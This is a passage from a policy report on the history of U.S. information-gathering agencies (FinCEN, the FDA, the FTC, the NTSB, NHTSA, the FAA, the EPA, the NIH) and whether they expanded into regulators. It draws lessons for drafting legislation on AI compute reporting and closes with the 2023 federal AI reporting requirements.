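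The 1972 rule was not premature by the standard used here. It covered large sums, and Congress had asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators. The trouble was that the rule proved hard to change. As early as 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* found that a $20,000 threshold would halve the number of reports, and that 30% to 40% of existing reports covered routine deposits by large businesses. Banks could exempt many of these customers but mostly did not, because the procedure confused them and they feared liability for mistakes. Congress eventually ordered the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. That report was years overdue in September 2026, when PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* described the Treasury as still considering an increase.

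A compute threshold that Congress fixed in FLOP would tighten in the same way, and probably faster, because the price of computation has fallen much more quickly than the value of the dollar. Developers far from the frontier would begin having to file reports, so the agency would receive more reports that were, on average, less worth reading.

### The retreat on company ownership

Reporting rules do sometimes disappear. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto, requiring most companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them so that criminals could not hide behind anonymous shell companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes what followed in *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN issued its rule in 2022, and the duty took effect in January 2024 for tens of millions of companies.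 Federal judges blocked it for some weeks, but the last of their nationwide orders lapsed in February 2025. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would stop penalising American companies and their owners, and FinCEN exempted them in an interim rule.

A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026, so only some foreign companies still have to report. FinCEN also announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* summarises their argument that FinCEN exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every company that Congress meant to cover.

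If the states are right, this is bureaucratic drift towards doing less than the law requires. The retreat also weakens the general claim that reporting duties are permanent, since this one lasted about fourteen months for American companies. However, the reversal followed a change of president and came before investigators had much time to learn whether the data was useful, so it offers little reassurance to someone who wants rules to follow the evidence.

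FinCEN was meanwhile tightening other reporting duties. Since early 2025 it has used temporary orders to make money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border report much smaller cash transactions. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes the September 2026 order, which covers transactions from $1,000. Each order can last only 180 days, but a time limit does little if the agency can renew its own power without asking anyone. FinCEN keeps renewing the orders, and the current one runs until March 2027.

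FinCEN's broader plans are also mixed. In November 2026 it dropped a 2020 plan to collect details on much smaller cross-border transfers, as Keely (2026) reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The plan would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Yet an April 2026 proposal would reduce paperwork for banks while giving FinCEN a new role in supervising them, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* explains. The current pattern seems to reflect the president's priorities of pursuing drug cartels and cutting business paperwork more than an effort by the agency to gain all the power it can.

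### The Bureau of Corporations

Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903, when many Americans feared that huge companies such as Standard Oil were crushing their competitors. Fishbein writes in *Records Management in the Bureau of Corporations* that President Theodore Roosevelt considered large companies efficient but believed that publicity would stop them from behaving unfairly. The Bureau could investigate and report on companies that traded across state lines, except railways and other carriers. The President decided which findings to make public.

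The Bureau's first leaders were the kind of staff that Topel's model predicts. Fishbein describes three lawyers under forty who, like the progressive movement, wanted the federal government to expand. In 1904 the first commissioner, James Garfield, proposed requiring a federal licence for companies trading across state lines, but Congress did not agree. A 1908 bill that would have let companies submit their business agreements to the Bureau for clearance also failed. For most of the Bureau's life, its leaders wanted it to regulate, but it never gained the power to do so.

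The Bureau's reports still had consequences. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which succeeded the Bureau, recommendations from its 1906 report on the transport of oil became part of that year's Hepburn Act. The act strengthened federal control of railway rates, but it gave the new powers to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways. The Bureau's work on the oil industry also helped the government prosecute Standard Oil. An information agency can therefore lead to more regulation without becoming a regulator itself.

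The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911 but also ruled that the main antitrust law banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. Companies no longer knew what was legal, and critics of big business feared that judges would allow too much, so a new commission appealed to both. According to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Trade Commission Act (1914)*, many businesses hoped that a single commission would tell them in advance which practices were unfair, since courts had reached inconsistent results.

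Congress passed the law creating the Federal Trade Commission in September 1914. Davies (1914), the last Commissioner of Corporations, explained it to the public in *The Federal Trade Commission*. The commission would have five members serving seven-year terms, with at most three from one party. It could order a company to stop using "unfair methods of competition". The Bureau of Corporations closed in March 1915, and Davies became the commission's first chairman.

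The government had thus investigated oil, tobacco, steel and other industries for twelve years before it created the new powers, and it was not responding to a sudden disaster. The law was not premature, although Congress left the commission to work out what "unfair" meant. The Bureau's staff had helped make federal supervision of companies respectable, but presidents, businesses and the courts had more influence on the timing and form of the new powers.

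The FTC later took a power that Congress had not clearly given it. The 1914 law contained a clause allowing the commission to make rules to carry out the law. For almost fifty years the commission treated this only as permission to set its own procedures. In the 1960s it began to use the clause to write binding rules for whole industries. A federal appeals court upheld this use in 1973, in a case about displaying octane numbers on petrol pumps. Congress confirmed the power in 1975 but made the procedure much slower, and in 1980 it restricted the commission again after the commission proposed limiting television advertising to children.

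This is the strongest warning for the drafter of a monitoring bill, because a clause that looks like routine administration can decades later become a general power to make rules. If the agency needs rules about report forms and deadlines, the bill should list those subjects and exclude all others.

### The chemists who became the FDA

Harvey Wiley became chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture in 1883. His office, called the Bureau of Chemistry from 1901, tested food for cheap or harmful substitutes and from 1887 published long reports on what it found. In 1902 Wiley began feeding borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers named the "Poison Squad". He also campaigned alongside women's clubs, doctors and state food inspectors for a national food and drug law.

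Starting in 1879, members of Congress introduced more than a hundred food and drug bills before one became law in June 1906. The Senate passed it a few days before *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, came out in February. The scandal over the novel, which many people credit for the law, probably mattered more in the House. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), gives much of the credit to Wiley, whose reputation and allies let him influence what elected politicians wanted. This is the clearest example of an information agency campaigning for the law that made it a regulator.

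The 1906 law banned adulterated and falsely labelled food and drugs. It assigned Wiley's bureau to find violations but left rule-making to three cabinet secretaries and punishment to the courts. The evidence for the basic ban was good, since chemists had documented adulteration for two decades. The evidence against some preservatives was weaker, and Wiley's Poison Squad trials had no separate control group. When Wiley tried to ban sodium benzoate, Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists to check Wiley's findings. The board concluded in 1909 that small amounts were harmless, and its review prevented a premature ban. Manufacturers still use the preservative.

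The agency took the name Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930. Three years later its officials helped to draft a replacement for the 1906 law, but the bill stalled in Congress for five years. During that time people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose maker had dissolved a useful drug in a toxic solvent without testing the mixture for safety. No law required such a test. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. FDA officials had prepared most of the law that Congress passed in 1938, but the deaths led Congress to pass it and to include a safety check before sale.

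The thalidomide disaster won a stalled drug bill the votes it needed in 1962, though it offered little evidence for the bill's main change, which required companies to prove that a new drug worked as well as that it was safe. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better safety data, which the 1938 law allowed her to do. Newspapers reported her story in July 1962, and Congress passed the bill in October. The existing law had largely protected Americans from thalidomide, and nobody had died because the drug's effectiveness as a sedative was unproven.

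Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how FDA reviewers in the 1950s increasingly considered whether a drug worked, reasoning that nobody can judge a risk without knowing the benefit. The FDA also proposed new rules for human trials in August 1962, before Congress acted. The agency had therefore already taken part of the power that Congress later confirmed.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, this was possible because an agency that can refuse a product can also decide what tests it wants to see. They add that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and owed much to cancer researchers outside the agency, so they were not simply its own invention. A monitoring agency that could not refuse anything would find it harder to expand this way.

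Economists still disagree about whether the 1962 requirement did more good than harm. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them, although the number had begun to fall before the law passed. But when the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had cleared under the 1938 law, it found about 30% of them ineffective, which is good evidence that the market had not been removing useless drugs on its own. The requirement may have been too strict, but waiting would probably not have solved the problem.

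*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) suggests that regulation may be easier to reverse in AI than in other fields. The FDA's history gives little reason to expect this of a licensing power. Congress has amended the agency's review of new drugs many times but has kept it since 1938.

### Registering hobby drones

The drone register of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how a simple register can grow, but the FAA is not an example of an information agency that turned into a regulator. It already had broad powers over aircraft when cheap drones became popular. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft flown as a hobby, as long as their owners met certain safety conditions. In December 2015 the FAA nevertheless required hobbyists to register any drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Registration cost $5 and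 took a few minutes online.

The FAA argued that an older law already required all aircraft owners to register and that it was merely ending its practice of exempting models. It skipped the usual period for public comment because it expected a rush of Christmas sales. Its main evidence of danger was that pilots had reported more than 650 drone sightings by early August 2015, compared with 238 in all of 2014. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, examined 764 such reports and found that pilots had explicitly described only 27 as near misses. The Academy had an interest in playing down the danger, but the reports were still a poor measure of it, because a pilot in a fast aircraft can easily mistake a bird or balloon for a drone.

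John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued the FAA, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that registration was a rule about model aircraft and that the 2012 law plainly forbade it. More than 800,000 people had registered by then. The FAA offered to refund their fees and delete their details. In December 2017, Congress restored the requirement in a defence spending law, and in 2018 it repealed the 2012 ban and required hobbyists to pass a safety test.

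The next step was remote identification, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity, its location and the location of its controls while it flies. Congress had asked for technical standards for this in 2016, while the registration case was still in court. The FAA proposed a rule in 2019 and received about 53,000 comments, many of them hostile. The final rule, published in January 2021, dropped a plan to make drones also send the data over the internet. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2022.

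The register made remote identification more useful, because the police can do little with a broadcast number unless they can connect it with an owner. Registers of AI chips or large training runs could likewise make it easier to write and enforce later rules that rely on them, so regulation could expand even without officials seeking more power.

Of the rules in these cases, registration is also the most likely to have been premature. No drone had yet caused a serious crash in the United States, and the FAA could have taken comments and collected better data on near misses first. But registration was so light a burden that even a small safety benefit might have justified it, and the Christmas rush gave the FAA some reason to hurry. The rule's worst fault was that Congress had forbidden it. Remote identification was more burdensome, but it is harder to call premature because it followed a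 request from Congress and years of consultation.

### How much of the growth came from the agencies themselves

The main steps show who added each power and whether the public had just had a shock.

| Year | New power | Who added it | Recent disaster or scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Action against adulterated food and drugs | Congress | Meat-packing scandal |
| 1914 | Orders against unfair competition | Congress | None |
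| 1938 | Safety evidence before a drug goes on sale | Congress | Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| 1950s | Attention to whether drugs work | FDA | None |
| 1962 | Proof that drugs work | Congress | Thalidomide |
| 1960s | Trade rules for whole industries | FTC | None |
| 1994 | Writing of the bank-reporting rules | Treasury | None |
| 2001 | Wider powers over banks | Congress | Attacks of 11 September |
| 2015 | Registration of hobby drones | FAA | None |
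| 2017 | The same registration, restored | Congress | None |
| 2021 | Reports on company ownership | Congress | None |
| 2021 | Remote identification of drones | FAA, at Congress's request | None |

The agencies took only three of these twelve steps by stretching their own powers, and Congress later approved all three. Another historian might choose different steps, but the agencies would probably still account for a minority of them. The hobbyists' clear victory in court lasted seven months. A tight statute can therefore usefully delay an agency and force a public vote, but it does not settle how far the agency's powers will eventually go.

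Counting laws understates officials' influence, because officials often wanted the laws that Congress passed. Wiley campaigned for the 1906 law, and FDA officials had a bill ready when a disaster made Congress willing to pass it. Institutional momentum probably explains much of the FDA's growth. It explains less about the FTC, since Congress rejected the Bureau of Corporations' requests for power and eventually closed the bureau. It explains very little about FinCEN, which struggled to write the rules Congress ordered.

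The evidence that agencies regulate too early is weaker than the evidence that they expand. Most of these powers came after years of investigation or addressed a harm that had already happened. Outside scientists and judges resisted the two clearest mistakes, Wiley's attack on sodium benzoate and the FAA's defiance of the 2012 law. Failing to update old rules looks like a more common problem. The $10,000 threshold, for example, has caused harm for decades, even though banks have only ever had to file reports under it.

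## Checking the claim against agencies that did not expand

Other American bodies have collected information for decades without becoming regulators, and at least one set of strict early rules became looser as evidence came in. The four cases here are an accident investigator, a pollution register, crash reports on automated cars, and safety rules for genetic engineering. The same four questions apply to each: what powers existed at the start, who added the next one, what the evidence was, and whether a disaster had just happened.

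### The accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can enter a crash site, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify. It announces the probable cause and recommends changes, but nobody has to adopt them. Congress has never given it power to make safety rules. The board is also still small. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) was for $145 million and 445 staff.

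Congress separated the NTSB from the regulators because an investigator often has to judge a regulator's work. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966) lists separating the investigation of major air accidents from regulation among the main issues in the committee's hearings on the new Department of Transportation. The NTSB opened in 1967 as an independent board inside that department. But the department also contained the FAA, so the board might have to criticise the department it belonged to. In 1974 Congress moved the board out of the department after concluding that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61*).

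A case from those years shows the harm that can follow when an agency has no power to order changes. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA did not order them and instead let the manufacturer ask airlines to modify the door. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

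Most recipients of NTSB recommendations do what the board asks, by its own count. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The rate changes so little from year to year that it is probably cumulative. In 2025, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026), the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptably answered and 9 as unacceptably answered, or 88% acceptable. That percentage leaves out recommendations still open, and some stay open for years.

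Acceptance also varies between regulators. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly 25% of the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 ended in unacceptable action or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to an analysis covered in Trains magazine's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic systems to stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

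Recipients can also move fast when they want to. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March and says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Its final report made 50 more. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained about the lack of progress on those 50.

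The NTSB's work has grown, but not into regulation. In 1996, for instance, Congress made it responsible for coordinating help to the families of air-crash victims. It probably stayed out of rule-making because other agencies already had that job. After a crash, Congress can order the FAA to act. AI may have no equivalent regulator, in which case a compute-monitoring agency would be the obvious place for lawmakers to put new powers after an AI disaster.

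The board's lack of power also helps it investigate. Airlines and manufacturers lend engineers to its investigations, and the law bars its probable-cause reports from lawsuits for damages. Companies might be less open with an investigator that could fine them.

### The pollution register

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following August, a leak from a plant in West Virginia with the same owner sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires large factories to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

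The reporting duty has expanded, but it still doesn't limit pollution, and a factory that reports accurately may release as much as other laws allow. The 1986 law let the EPA add chemicals and industries, and in the 1990s the agency added 286 chemicals and seven industries, including metal mining. In 2006 it let more factories use a shorter form, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. By 2022 the list had 827 chemicals, and 21,752 facilities reported releases of 3.3 billion pounds, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

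The EPA had less reason to stretch this law because it could already limit pollution under other laws. The inventory still influenced those laws. The first national figures, published in 1989, drew attention to how much toxic air pollution was legal, and many people credit them with helping to pass stricter controls in 1990. Reports from the Bureau of Corporations had also contributed to railway rules that another agency enforced.

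Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% in the inventory's first decade or so. According to EPA's *Trends in Releases*, total releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, mainly because metal mines disposed of less waste on land. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline came from disclosure.

There is good evidence that publicity affected companies. *Pollution as News* (1995), by the economist James Hamilton, found that companies in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. However, those companies may also have had the most opportunities left to cut emissions cheaply.

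At the same time, governments were also phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and factories were preparing for the new air-pollution controls. All large factories in the covered industries began reporting together, so researchers can't compare them with similar factories that kept their releases private.

Some of the reported improvement may also not be real. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with the EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the drops that companies claimed. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) examined Massachusetts factories that stopped reporting because their use of a chemical fell below the legal threshold. Their releases disappear from the data even if the amounts have barely changed. Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the state's apparent decline.

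Disclosure therefore probably reduced pollution, but by less than the headline figures suggest. A compute threshold could mislead in the same way as the Massachusetts one. If developers kept their training runs just below it, the agency would see fewer large runs and might wrongly conclude that AI development was slowing.

### Crash reports on automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A company had to report a serious crash within a day if the system had been on in the 30 seconds beforehand. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the reporting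 requirement was to last three years.

NHTSA issued the order under an old power to demand reports, without a new law, and no single disaster prompted it. The agency could already set safety standards and make companies recall dangerous cars, so the case can show whether a reporting duty grows, but not whether an agency that can only gather information becomes a regulator.

The reports proved useful. Reuters reported in December 2024, in *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes*, that NHTSA had received data on more than 2,700 crashes, and that the data had influenced ten investigations and nine safety recalls. NHTSA also fined the robotaxi company Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Researchers at the agency use the data too. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and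 Crash Type*, analysed what self-driving cars were doing just before 1,493 crashes.

Nobody can tell from the data which company's cars are safest. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by mid-October 2024, but it had more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals did. It also learned of crashes that they might miss, because its cars send data back automatically. NHTSA does not collect mileage, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. In 2026 it refused requests to add mileage, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects rather than to rate companies on safety.

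Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the order, which it considered excessive. Instead, NHTSA narrowed it in April 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June, made these changes:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one.
- They need not report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed away.
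- They can leave out some minor crashes of self-driving cars, for instance when another vehicle hits one and does less than $1,000 of damage.
- They no longer have to file a report every month when nothing has happened, and usually only one company has to report each crash.

NHTSA based some of these cuts on experience. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to have staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused investigators. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA later opened an investigation into Tesla for filing reports months late, according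 to Gizmodo's *Tesla Takes So Long to Report Crash Data*.

The order remains in force in 2026, and its current version expires in April 2028. A US paperwork law also requires the White House budget office to approve such data collections every few years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA asked for three more years of approval and announced plans to make the order more permanent by turning it into a regulation. It estimated that the 2025 changes and companies' growing experience would cut the industry's reporting work by 39%, from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

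Rules on how automated cars must drive may follow. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said the agency aimed to finish such rules before Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had recently recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. The rules are still at the earliest stage, and the Office of Management and Budget lists them as deregulatory because they are meant to replace differing state laws. NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for brake pedals.

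If regulators issue the driving rules, they will do so after more than five years of crash reports, so the rules will be hard to call premature. Industry demand will also be part of the reason for them. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opposed the reporting order, called in 2024 for a federal approval process to replace state laws.

### The rules for genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that modified bacteria, such as those carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. Scientists drew up provisional safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

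The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They ranked experiments by their supposed danger, required safer laboratories and weaker strains of bacteria for the higher ranks, and banned six kinds of experiment. Nobody had yet fallen ill from the new technique, and the NIH had little evidence of how dangerous it was. Critics of early regulation fear strict rules based on so little evidence, but the NIH soon relaxed these.

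| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1977 | Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, conclude that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* is very unlikely to cause an epidemic |
| January 1979 | The NIH relaxes many requirements and exempts about a third of experiments |
| March 1979 | NIH scientists report that a mouse virus is far less infectious when bacteria carry its genes |
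| January 1980 | The NIH lets most work with the usual strain proceed at the lowest level of containment |
| April 1982 | The NIH lifts the outright bans, though some experiments still need special approval |

The guidelines were easy to revise partly because they were a condition of NIH funding rather than a statute. The NIH director could change them after publishing a proposal and taking advice. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. If one had, restrictions based on the early fears might have been much harder to remove.

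The evidence was also unusually easy to get. Scientists could test a feared accident by giving mice altered bacteria by mouth or injection, and a reassuring result applied to hundreds of similar experiments. Because the guidelines gave each kind of experiment its own level of containment, the NIH could relax one requirement and keep the others.

Finally, the people who wanted looser rules were well organised, and the NIH listened to them. The guidelines burdened biologists, who understood the evidence and sat on the committee that advised on changes. The NIH also wanted the research to succeed. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), the historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised how much control scientists had over the debate about the risks of their own work. The features that made the guidelines quick to correct would also have made them easy to weaken on poor evidence. In 1978 the government added more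 members from outside science to the committee.

Whether the 1976 guidelines were premature is debatable. Reassuring evidence arrived within a year, so briefly extending the voluntary pause might have avoided some unnecessary requirements. But without any rules, frightened local governments might have imposed stricter ones. Even with the guidelines in place, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for months.

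The NIH committee's mission did later expand, but the NIH eventually reversed the expansion. In the 1980s the committee began reviewing proposals for gene therapy in patients, which the FDA also reviewed. The NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials in the 1990s and ended the committee's review of them in 2019. By then doctors had decades of experience with gene therapy, and the FDA was still checking each trial.

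AI is a harder case in at least one respect, because officials may learn little about the next model from a safety test of the current one. The usual strain of *E. coli*, by contrast, stayed much the same while scientists studied it.

### How many agencies survive

Individual cases cannot show how common any of these outcomes is. Political scientists have counted how many federal agencies survive, and their counts are the nearest thing to a general rate.

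Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 organisations that existed inside US government departments in 1923 to see whether they survived to 1973. He found that 148 had, a survival rate of about 85%. Their annual death rate was about half the failure rate of businesses in the same period. People who think government programmes last for ever often cite Kaufman, though he was not sure that agencies were immortal.

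In contrast, David Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62% of agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997. Agencies were more likely to close when their founders' political opponents came to power.

The figures differ mainly because Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, many of which had survived their riskiest early years. He also compared only two dates, 1923 and 1973. If Congress had created 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1940, his method would have recorded 40 new agencies in 1973 and no closures. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his count includes those that closed early.

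Kaufman and Lewis also counted different things. Kaufman looked only at organisations inside government departments, and he counted one as surviving if it stayed intact, even if its name and task changed. Lewis included independent agencies and counted some thorough reorganisations as closures, even though another body might have continued the work. Neither figure is wrong, but Lewis's is the better guide to a new agency's chances of survival because a new agency has yet to get through its early years.

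Survival is also different from expansion. An agency can last for a century without gaining the power to make rules, and a rule can outlive the agency that wrote it, so the studies don't measure how persistent rules are. They do show that a new agency could easily disappear, and having few powers would not protect it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress expert advice on science and technology but regulated nobody, lost its funding in 1995 after a new majority took over.

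### Why the remembered cases mislead

People looking for examples will mostly think of agencies that grew, because agencies that became powerful have famous histories and few people write about an office that published statistics for thirty years and then merged with another.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 agencies start with only the power to collect information, and 10 of them become regulators. If writers remember 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90, the rate among the remembered agencies is 8 out of 13, or about 62%, while the true rate is 10%.

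Looking for counterexamples does not solve this problem, because whoever chooses the cases also chooses the proportion that grew. The even split in the table below, four cases with growth and four without, is therefore not evidence of how often agencies grow.

| Case | Powers at the start | Next main change, and who made it | Evidence at the time | Recent disaster or scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
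| FinCEN, 1990 | Analyse and advise | Treasury gave it the bank-reporting rules, 1994 | Two decades of bank reports | No |
| Bureau of Corporations, 1903 | Investigate and report | Congress replaced it with a regulator, 1914 | Eleven years of investigations | No |
| Bureau of Chemistry, later the FDA | Test and report | Congress banned adulterated food and drugs, 1906 | Strong on adulteration, weaker on some preservatives | Yes |
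| FAA drone register, 2015 | Broad powers over aircraft, but a ban on rules for hobby drones | A court struck the register down and Congress restored it, 2017 | Unreliable sightings by pilots | No |
| NTSB, 1967 | Investigate and recommend | Congress made it fully independent, 1974 | Experience of conflicts between investigators and regulators | Yes |
| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Demand and publish reports | EPA added chemicals and industries, 1990s | Several years of reports | No |
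| NHTSA crash reports, 2021 | Demand reports, set standards and order recalls | NHTSA narrowed the reporting duty, 2025 | Four years of reports | No |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Set conditions for research funding | NIH relaxed them, from 1979 | Expert review and experience in laboratories | No |

The table shows that expansion is not inevitable. The NTSB has investigated accidents for more than half a century without rule-making power, and another agency relaxed strict rules within three years. The table also shows that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a body to become a regulator. Congress replaced the Bureau of Corporations with a regulator without a disaster, and the NTSB has remained an investigator despite air crashes.

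But the comparison is weaker than its eight rows suggest, because only FinCEN, the two early bureaus and the NTSB began as bodies limited to gathering information and giving advice. Three of those four became regulators or were replaced by one. The other cases are reporting duties or rules at agencies that already had wider powers, so they are better evidence about whether a requirement grows than about whether an agency does.

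In the cases without growth, regulators already had other powers they could use, which may not be true for AI. The NTSB could leave rules to the FAA and other regulators, and the EPA and NHTSA could act under other powers they already had, so nobody needed to turn the information-gathering itself into regulation.

A proper test would follow every body that a government founded with only information powers during some period, including those that closed, for decades. It would measure how many gained rule-making power and how long that took, and then check the evidence behind their first rules. Kaufman and Lewis studied agency survival in this way, but their results do not measure the rate of mission creep.

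## Checking the claim against AI oversight bodies since 2023

The US government has started, stopped and renamed several kinds of AI oversight since 2023, so we can follow them from the beginning instead of relying on the cases people remember. The record covers only three years, and the two presidents in that period disagreed about regulation. Even so, the outcome is odd because the main reporting duty disappeared and the federal testing centre stayed small, yet for some weeks in 2026 the government controlled who could use some of the world's most powerful AI models.

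### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 put the Commerce Department in charge of its reporting requirements for training runs, computing clusters and red-team safety tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order also required developers to describe how they protected finished models from theft (Federal Register, 2023).

Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days.

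In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) would have required any American person or organisation to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a large training run or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the respondent would have had to answer within 30 days, with seven days for any follow-up. A company that had reported once would have had to report again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. NHTSA later stopped requiring carmakers to file empty reports of this kind.

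The proposal was narrower than the order in some ways, since it left out the lower threshold for biological models and applied only to clusters with faster internal connections. But it also removed the condition that a cluster's machines sit in a single data centre, and it let BIS ask about matters outside the listed topics, one of which was any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS could therefore have asked for much more without writing a new rule.

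Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the proposal. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, but Anthropic wanted to report twice a year and have more time to answer, and OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. Governments had mostly used it for one-off surveys, but BIS wanted continuous reports with no end date. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that an emergency law should not be used this way in peacetime. Bullock thinks the section is broad enough to make the rule legal, and no court has had to decide. Although the reporting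 duty was a new use of the law, the president had ordered it, so it is poor evidence of officials extending their own powers.

The order itself gave some support to the fear that these reports would lead to rules. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, and it told officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), which announced the BIS proposal, also described a larger aim than keeping a register, calling the information vital for ensuring that the technology would "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

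BIS surveyed selected companies once, in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the rule. As with the reports on company ownership, a change of president ended the reporting duty before the government had learned much about whether the information was useful.

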